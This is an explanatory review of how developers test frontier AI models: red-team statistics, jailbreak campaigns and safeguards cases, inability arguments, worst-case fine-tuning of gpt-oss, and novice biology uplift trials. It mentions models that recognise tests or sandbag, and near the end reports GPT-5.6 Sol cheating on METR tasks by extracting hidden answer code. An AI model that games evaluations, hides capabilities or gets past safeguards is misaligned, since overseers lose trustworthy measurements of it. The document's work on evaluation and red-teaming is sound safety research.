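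Even a correct bound covers only attempts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and adversarial users don't draw theirs at random. For example, a lock could have 20 switches, each either up or down, and open for exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible settings. A tester who tries 10,000 different settings at random has less than a 1 per cent chance of opening it. But if the lock clicks whenever a switch is moved to the correct position, an intruder who listens for the click can open it in at most 20 steps by checking each switch once. The random test accurately estimates how often random settings work, but it doesn't measure how easily the intruder can find the right one.

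A model's responses can help an attacker improve later attempts, even if they reveal only a little about what would work. Once one attacker finds a prompt that gets past the refusals or filters and shares it, others can succeed on their first try, so the original success rate no longer describes their chances.

Kaur argues, without assuming anything about how attackers search, that a test puts an upper bound on the rate of harm only for the kinds of prompt it includes. A model could pass a test and still fail nearly everywhere in real use if it fails on a kind of prompt that users send constantly but the test almost never contains. To apply the result to real use, a developer needs evidence that the test resembles what users will do. When Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they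 resembled the queries. The comparison covers ordinary users rather than attackers because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

The "evidential ceiling" is Kaur's name for the most that one test result can prove within a fixed budget. It starts from two hypotheses, that the model's risk is elevated (H₁) or that it is acceptable (H₀). The weight of a result *r* is the likelihood ratio:

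Λ(*r*) = P(*r* | H₁) / P(*r* | H₀)

A ratio of one half, for example, halves the odds that the risk is elevated, which is one bit of evidence for safety. The ceiling for safety is the largest value of |log₂ Λ(*r*)| among the results that favour H₀ and are possible within the budget. When testers use a fixed list of prompts, no result favours safety more than a clean run, so the ceiling is the value of |log₂ Λ(*r*)| for a clean run.

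If none of the 10,000 prompts gets a harmful answer, that is 7.2 bits of evidence that the rate of harmful answers is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, but only 0.7 bits that it is 1 in 20,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should want the odds that the model is unsafe cut a hundredfold. That takes 914 prompts without a failure if the failure rate in question is 1 in 100, and 92,096 if it is 1 in 10,000.

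These results assume that the prompts are roughly independent, that the budget limits their number, and that the rule for scoring an answer as harmful stays fixed. Reanalysing the scores later cannot raise the ceiling, but a more sensitive rule that also counts borderline answers would make failures more frequent and so easier to detect. The model must also behave in the test as it does in use, because a model that recognises a test could give no harmful answers under either hypothesis.

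The attempts in an adaptive attack aren't independent, because each one depends on the last. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as a single trial. A red team that sends 10,000 prompts over a month while learning from the replies has one result, so the rule of three doesn't apply to the 10,000 prompts. Another trial would require starting again with different people and no shared information. To interpret that one result, testers need to know how often such a campaign would succeed against a model with weak defences.

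Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a reference model on which the attack method ought to succeed. FAR.AI's comparison has something like one, because the toolkit that failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found hundreds of jailbreaks in the other two models. The toolkit therefore works on some models. The control is imperfect, because FAR.AI chose attacks for which defences already exist. Such attacks may work well on models without those defences, but the results would still be weak evidence of what a new attack would do to a model that has them.

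### From red-team effort to expected harm

The strongest reply to the argument for relying on inability alone is the safeguards case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, which includes attacker effort in its estimate of expected harm. Davies, whose team has broken the safeguards of every system it tested, is a co-author.

The developer first asks specialists to write harmful requests that represent the route to harm they are worried about. If there are too many routes to cover, they can choose tasks that are particularly easy or close to harmless uses. A person who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

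Next, a red team tries to get answers from the protected model. It consists of contractors, who earn a wage plus a bonus for success, and outsiders, who are paid only for requests they get answered. None of them should own shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the release to go ahead. They have at least the information and resources a novice would have, including a cash budget and access to jailbreaks that are for sale. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer.

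Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would learn little about the other defences. In the main test, the developer tells attackers when they would have been banned, without banning them, and adds time to their record. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The timing of repairs also needs adjusting for the test. In the example, the company retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-team member with a universal jailbreak could get answers to the whole set of requests before the next retraining. The researchers assume that a novice has no use for more than three answers a day, so during the test the company retrains after three successful answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

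The result is a curve for each attacker that relates time spent to requests answered. The developer combines the curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the total time that someone must spend on evasion to get *r* answers. This goes into the uplift model, which calculates annual risk as:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from each success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the uplift.

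The red-team result enters through *p*(*t*). If a person with the unprotected model makes *Q* requests per day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, and the model assumes the same chance of success at the end:

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose, for example, that ten people a year attempt an attack, and that the safeguards triple the time needed for any given amount of progress. Someone who persists for three months then gets only as far as they would have in one month with an unprotected model.

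| Time people are willing to spend | Share of people | Chance of success without AI | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One month** | 60% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| **Three months** | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| **One year** | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4.5% |
| **Average** | | 0.47% | 2.8% | 0.87% |

With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.047 without AI, 0.28 with the unprotected model and 0.087 with the protected one. The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.233 successes a year to 0.04, although every attacker can eventually get past them. The developer decides whether 0.04 is acceptable by multiplying it by the damage per success and comparing the product with the limit it has set.

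The calculation depends on six assumptions:

- No one succeeds by this route in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards don't change which requests people make, or in what order.
- People want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more.

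Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues acknowledge that some of these are false but think developers can choose cautious versions of all of them. Too much caution is also a problem, because a model that always predicts disaster would lead to restrictions on useful products, and people would soon stop trusting it.

The developer also commits to three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keeps the red team working after release, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate rises above the limit. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025), a summary of the case, describes the results of this testing as a continuous signal of risk. The red team can search public forums and illicit markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. The developer offers rewards for reported jailbreaks and buys those on sale if the price falls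 to what a novice might pay.

### Where real attackers differ from the red team

The case concerns novices, and the red team's times are not meant to predict what a well-funded group could do. Such a group can hire experts like those at AISI, who need hours to get past safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues deal with these groups in a separate premise, that the model can't raise the risk except by helping novices along the chosen route. The evidence for this premise is expert judgement about capability tests. So for better-funded attackers, the safeguards case relies on an inability claim, that the model would add little to what they can already do, and the red team's results are not evidence for that claim.

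Even among novices, the estimate depends on how long people are willing to keep trying, which no red team can measure. In the example above, if the share who would persist for a year were 20 per cent instead of 10 per cent, and the share who would give up after a month were 50 per cent instead of 60 per cent, the uplift would rise from 0.04 to 0.065 successes a year, even though the safeguards hadn't changed. The figures for persistence come from surveys of experts, and if they are poor guesses, measuring the red team's time precisely can't make up for it.

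A shared jailbreak does more damage because it violates the assumption that attempts are independent. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes no effort to use, the uplift in the example rises from 0.04 to 0.233. In AISI's earlier test, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. Some components of FAR.AI's successful attacks were also public, and FAR.AI estimates that a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Attackers may organise such sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

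Measured effort is an even worse guide to attacks that nobody has found yet. The developer draws a smooth curve through the red team's results, but a new method can suddenly make the measured times irrelevant. AISI announced its automated attack only two months after publishing the seven-hour figure. The safeguards case assumes that such a discovery has happened, rather than trying to predict it, and assesses whether the developer would have time to react.

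In the simulation by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, the risk takes three months to pass the limit and the response takes one, which leaves the developer about two months to notice the jailbreak. Both figures are illustrative, since the one-month response is arbitrary and the three months depend on the chosen settings. Still, the example shows that after a serious failure, the strength of the argument depends on how quickly the developer finds out and acts.

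Companies may be slow to learn of new jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that participants must sign broad confidentiality agreements and that the companies grade the findings themselves. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both writers have a stake in better treatment for people who find jailbreaks, but if they are right, a company could keep calculating a low risk from its red team's results while outsiders already know of jailbreaks the team hasn't found.

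GAO's tests are a small, real-world sample of how companies respond to an attack in progress. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic later asked for more details so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, but a company can't count on a criminal to provide such details.

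Repairs could also come too late. GAO had its plans in less than 12 hours, so a repair that runs every 24 hours might not have stopped an investigator from getting one. Early success matters less in an attack that takes months of further questions, because each repair forces the attacker to look for a new jailbreak. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues address this slower kind of attack and leave harms that arrive within days as an open problem.

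Safeguards on one model also can't prevent someone else from building another. AISI points out that the cost of developing a given capability level has historically fallen quickly, which makes it harder to ensure that every model with a dangerous capability is well defended. It values strong safeguards on the leading models partly for the delay they provide, sometimes called an adaptation buffer. Governments and companies can use that time to repair vulnerable software or protect infrastructure. In the uplift model, such work lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does, even after someone finds a jailbreak.

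## How developers show that a model cannot do something

A developer can't test an inability claim by having its model help build a real weapon, so it uses safe proxy tasks and argues from the results to the dangerous one. Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six steps:

1. A red team lists the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the model.
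2. The red team designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after further training on them.
4. Further training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at those tasks.
5. The model will remain unable for as long as people use it, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough, compared with real users and the model, at finding harmful plans.

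In one illustration, terrorists plan to ask a chatbot for complete instructions for a biological weapon. The proxy task is a set of questions about developing such weapons, and a model passes if it gets more than half of them right.

A test can settle only step 3. The other steps are judgements about whether the testers chose the right tasks, whether they tried hard enough and whether the result will last. For step 4, Clymer and colleagues trust training on worked examples more than reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If no attempt earns a reward, training has nothing to strengthen, so a model may look unable to do a task that it could do by a method it never tried.

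Step 5 covers changes in the model over time. A model that keeps learning after release might have hundreds of conversations with biology professors and become able to provide steps it couldn't provide when the developer tested it. The developer can watch for this and withdraw the model, but only if it has kept the weights secure. An inability argument that depends on continued checking therefore needs the same protection for the weights as an argument from safeguards.

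### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues apply these steps to cyber risk. They start with the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence.

Goemans and colleagues first separate conventional attacks from new kinds of attack. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models that each name an actor, a method and a target. Actors range from novices to well-funded states, methods include targeted phishing and malicious software, and some targets are much better defended than others. Nobody could test every combination, so the developer concentrates on the easiest risk models, those where the least sophisticated capabilities would be enough to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder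 ones.

This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that attacks that are hard for people are also hard for models. A model might lose track of long tasks, and so fail at an attack that any patient beginner could manage, but still be good at reading obscure code that most professionals can't understand.

The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each risk model, sets a threshold score and runs the evaluation. The worked example uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. In this example, "no uplift" means that a technical non-expert using the model performs worse than someone from a higher tier, such as a cybersecurity apprentice.

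| Stage | Worked example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk model** | A technical non-expert finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure | Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list leaves them out |
| **Proxy tasks** | One set of exercises in finding flaws and another in exploiting them | A developer eager to release the model picks tasks that it does badly |
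| **Threshold** | The score of a cybersecurity apprentice who has only internet search | Volunteers lack a real attacker's motivation, so the comparison scores are misleading |
| **Evaluation** | The model attempts the exercises as an agent, with some human oversight | Testers stop before they find the best prompts and tools |

Developers can also run the evaluation with people who use the model in conversation. Goemans and colleagues want both kinds of test where the risk model calls for it, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that gets more out of the model than a conversation would.

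Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the developer promises to monitor for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This part of the template depends on what the developer does later, so it isn't an inability claim. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

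Doubts about the separate claims also accumulate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated the effect for a seven-part fragment of this template. Being 95 per cent confident in the fragment's conclusion requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70 per cent. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and must all be true, so a developer with several separate arguments for the same claim could do better. But Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3 per cent to be very hard to reach for any part that involves judging uncertain future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

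### What failing a proxy task implies

Let *T* be the dangerous task and *X* the proxy. The inference from one to the other is:

If a model can do *T*, it can do *X*.

This model cannot do *X*.

Therefore it cannot do *T*.

The logic is valid, so the argument depends on whether the first line is true. For it to be true, nobody could do *T* without being able to do *X*. The reverse need not hold, so a model that passes the proxy may still be unable to do the real task.

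A correlation between the proxy task and the dangerous task isn't enough to show that a model that fails the first can't do the second. In a group of 20 models, ten might be able to do the dangerous task. If nine of those ten pass the proxy and nine of the ten harmless models fail it, the proxy is a good predictor by most standards, but one in ten of the models that fail it is dangerous. Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as correlated with the real capability, but they set a stricter condition for an adequate proxy, that failing it means the risk model is of no concern.

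Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a model that fails a proxy task may still be able to do the dangerous task by a route the testers didn't anticipate. The threshold can also be wrong. If the real task takes only enough skill to score 60 per cent on the proxy, but the testers set the pass mark at 80, a model that scores 70 will fail the test and still be dangerous. The model may also fail for a reason that wouldn't matter in real use, such as a time limit or awkward test software.

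Testers can guard against some of these errors by choosing easy proxies, because a model that can't manage a basic component of a task is unlikely to manage the whole. But harmless models then start passing them too. As models improve, developers run out of easy tasks that their models still fail and have to rely on harder ones whose connection to the real danger is less certain.

### Worst-case further training

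When a company publishes a model's weights, attackers can train the model too, so steps 3 and 4 matter most. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

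OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, and then to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. In biology, it compared the model with three open-weight models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its own o3 that didn't refuse. In hacking, it compared the model only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

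On the four main biology tests, the trained model scored one point above o3 on unwritten laboratory know-how and below it on the other three. On a test that asks for long answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the trained model beat the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The trained model scored below the experts' 54 per cent on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

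The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The original model never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals did not help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three quarters of them. In the simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

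According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. In biology, much of the support for that conclusion is that the trained model is no better overall than o3, which is below High. But o3 wasn't far below. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations. The exception was finding mistakes in protocols, so the conclusion depended heavily on that one test.

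METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considers one urgent recommendation, to give clear criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how the trained model compared with o3, but not how far either was from the High threshold. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days.

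By the standard of Clymer and colleagues, the biology result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and only briefly tried training on worked examples, in their work on hacking. They acknowledge other reasons they may have fallen short of the model's limit, including small training sets, simple software around the model and the absence of biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker with better software or those documents might do better.

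Wallace and colleagues also concluded that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. This conclusion is about how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers could already download, so it would hold even if all the models were dangerous. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open-weight models past the High threshold without any single release seeming like a large step.

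### A laboratory trial with novices

Written tests leave out manual laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

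Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce this difference. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

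So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they observed without models, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

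That interval is compatible with models slightly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. A null result means that the researchers didn't detect an effect, whereas an inability claim needs evidence that any effect is too small to matter, so the upper end of the interval has to fall below whatever uplift counts as dangerous. The pooled estimate would support the claim for these tasks and these users if the limit were a threefold increase, but not if it were a twofold increase.

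Nobody has agreed on such a limit. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The interval excludes a fivefold uplift, but a smaller increase in the risk of an outbreak could still be unacceptable.

The trial also measured how much the models typically helped novices, and an adversarial user may be more persistent or more skilled than a typical novice. Four in ten participants who had access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, although heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and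 let people do the tasks separately.

Results depend heavily on the choice of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so these novices also got less from the models than they could have. The intervals from the two studies don't overlap, but one study measures accuracy on problems and the other measures success at the laboratory bench. A developer who tested only the computer-based tasks might conclude that a model was dangerous when novices still couldn't do the physical work.

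The laboratory result also applies to models that are now old. Participants mostly used models available in June 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), argues that AI policy needs more studies of this depth, but that they often don't fit companies' release schedules. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, so a company that waited for a similar trial before each release would delay each model by months. If it releases the model first, it must rely on a trial of an older model, which can't show that the new one lacks the capability.

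### Safety margins

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which summarises the template by Goemans and colleagues, adds the caveat that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests measure the real capability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging.

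Developers usually leave a safety margin between the measured ability and the dangerous one, wide enough to cover these errors. On a test of 100 questions with a danger level of 60 per cent, for example, they might allow ten points for better elicitation after release.

| | Model scores 20% | Model scores 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper end of the 95 per cent interval for sampling error** | 28% | 50% |
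| **After adding ten points for better elicitation** | 38% | 60% |
| **Margin left for a badly placed threshold or a poor proxy** | 22 points | None |

Both models are below the danger level, but only the one that scored 20 per cent leaves room for a further mistake. The ten-point allowance is invented, and a realistic one is hard to choose because testers have to estimate gains from methods that nobody has tried yet.

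Testers can also measure the margin with easier versions of the task, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. The hacking results for gpt-oss, for example, show a wide margin. The model did well on exercises for high-school students but much less well on professional ones. Without hints, it made no progress in the simulated networks, which were still simpler than a real company's. The margin was much narrower in biology, where the comparison model had already beaten experts on three of four evaluations.

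One model's wide margin below a risk threshold doesn't carry over to its successors. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues described all the models they had evaluated as meaningfully below OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra met the more serious Critical threshold.

### Assumptions about present and future models

A developer that tests only at intervals needs to know how quickly the safety margin could disappear between tests. Barnett and Thiergart, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list assumptions that developers make, often without stating them, when they argue that a model cannot do something. Three concern the model under test: the testers have considered every relevant threat, the proxy tasks are valid, and elicitation was adequate.

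Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, because testers then have to match only what malicious people could find, and they have better access to the model than customers do. If the model itself might be the adversary, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly find that many of the assumptions behind their own arguments, including inability arguments about models that covertly pursue their own goals, still need substantial research.

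Developers who want a warning before the next model becomes dangerous look for precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities that they expect to appear first. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions behind this practice:

- The developer has considered the threats that the next generation of models could pose.
- The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities.
- A model can't become dangerous without first acquiring the precursors.
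- Testers can elicit the precursors when they are present.
- The gap in computing power between the precursors and the dangerous capability is large enough for tests to catch the precursors in time.
- The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power.
- The developer can forecast accurately from all this.

They consider the assumptions about order and timing especially hard to justify. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden backdoor, but for many capabilities researchers have no good way to tell which will come first. The same underlying improvement might also produce a precursor and a dangerous capability together, in which case the precursor would give no warning.

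Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. They acknowledge that developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions about future models, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would immediately stop a great deal of work. A regulator could instead require developers only to list their assumptions and have them reviewed, which would let outsiders see which steps of an inability argument a developer had tested and which it had only assumed.

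## When testers fail to bring out what a model can do

Every inability argument assumes that testers brought out every capability that attackers could, and this may be impossible to verify. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. When a model fails a test, testers have no principled way to tell whether another prompt, better software or more training would have made it succeed. If so, inability claims depend on the testers' effort, much as safeguard claims do.

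The argument's main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Researchers on Project Naptime later built new software around the same model, and the model then exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

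Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might become good enough once a user shows it some examples, because models can learn from material in a conversation.

The argument is logically correct. But Barnett and Thiergart also claim that a failed test isn't strong evidence that the capability is missing. Whether that is true depends, as in Kaur's calculations, on how likely the test was to bring out the capability. The first CyberSecEval 2 result was weak evidence because one software change overturned it. A failure that persisted through many such changes would be much stronger evidence.

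Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse, where testers only have to match what people could elicit. They think testers can probably outperform amateurs already, but still consider it "extremely likely" that current tests overlook important threats or leave capabilities hidden. Whether that matters for a particular release depends on how much more attackers could elicit than testers do.

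### Measured sizes of the elicitation gap

Davidson and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare such gaps. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, they sorted the ways of improving a trained model into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises the model's work), choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Because the techniques help on different tasks, they converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique makes a model perform as well as one trained with ten times the computing power, its gain is ten.

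Gundlach, Brown and colleagues summarise the results as gains of 10 to 100 times for some techniques. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research that puts the improvement at 5 to 20 times. Even the lowest of these figures exceeds the fourfold increase in effective training compute that METR (2024), in its example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, treats as a step that needs its own safety decision. A good scaffold could therefore improve a model by more than such a step without anyone training a new model.

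Prompting seems to add little when the developer has already trained a model well. METR (2024) measured this with agents (models that software allows to act over many steps) built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, OpenAI's further training raised the agents' success by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools produced smaller gains that could have been chance. The 26-point gain also roughly indicates how much further training can do, but the company that built the models did that training. Wallace and colleagues gained very little when they trained gpt-oss to be better at hacking.

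Changes to the surrounding software have produced much larger differences. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. It scored 99.9 per cent under a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. The second setup cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

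OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 per cent to 38.3 per cent after OpenAI turned on two settings, which retain the model's reasoning and condense long histories. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, already use both. The standard test therefore gave the model less support than ordinary customers get, and a determined attacker could add more. ARC Prize keeps its setup minimal to compare models from different companies fairly, but a test of danger should match what an attacker would use.

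Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports an even larger difference for Claude Opus 5. It claims a score of 99.95 per cent with its software, whereas the model scored 30.16 per cent on the public leaderboard. No independent party appears to have checked the claim.

Specialised software doesn't always help. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI tailor to their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Neither product did better than METR's scaffolds with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. This result may differ from the one on ARC-AGI-3 because the puzzle test discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so restoring it fixed a serious handicap, whereas METR's scaffolds already worked well.

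### Computing budgets and repeated attempts

Testers usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can process during an attempt. Until late 2025 this rarely mattered, because most models got stuck early and more tokens didn't help them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes how that changed. When AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using more than 10 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average run cost about $10, and none reached $60.

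A low token limit is especially likely to hide a model's ability to do long tasks. In later work, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent may therefore run out of tokens on a long task that it could have finished with a larger budget. For example, AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for one of its simulated network attacks, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

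For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon in hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI used a stricter horizon here, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a limit that made little difference to one generation may seriously understate what the next can do. AISI knew that its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens lowered the scores, but kept it in its comparisons because without it the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

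An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. At AISI's average of $10 a run, they would cost $200. Wallace and colleagues estimated 367 attempts per exercise for gpt-oss, and even those would cost less than $4,000 at that price.

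This calculation suits hacking, where an attacker can quickly see whether an exploit works. It is less relevant when checking an answer is slow or expensive. A novice with 20 different plans for a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which one is correct, and testing each could take weeks. The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently. If the model lacks essential knowledge, every attempt will fail for the same reason.

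There is no single measurement of how much outsiders can improve a model after release, because they can combine all these methods and invent new ones. Some of the improvement requires no invention, since, as AISI points out, larger token budgets become affordable as token prices fall. If success keeps rising by a constant amount each time the number of tokens doubles, then each halving of the price raises success by that amount for an attacker who spends the same money.

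Small shortfalls can also compound. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of a test with nine separate settings, such as tools, reasoning mode and scaffolding. If a tester gets 95 per cent of the possible performance from each setting and the losses multiply, the result is 63 per cent (0.95^9) of what the model could do. At 90 per cent for each setting, the result is 39 per cent. In practice the settings interact, and good choices in one can compensate for poor choices in another, so the true loss could be much smaller.

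### Results that depend on scoring

Testers can also disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, using both the finished model and a version without its safeguards. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules for handling these attempts.

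| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **As failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **As missing data** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **As success** | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

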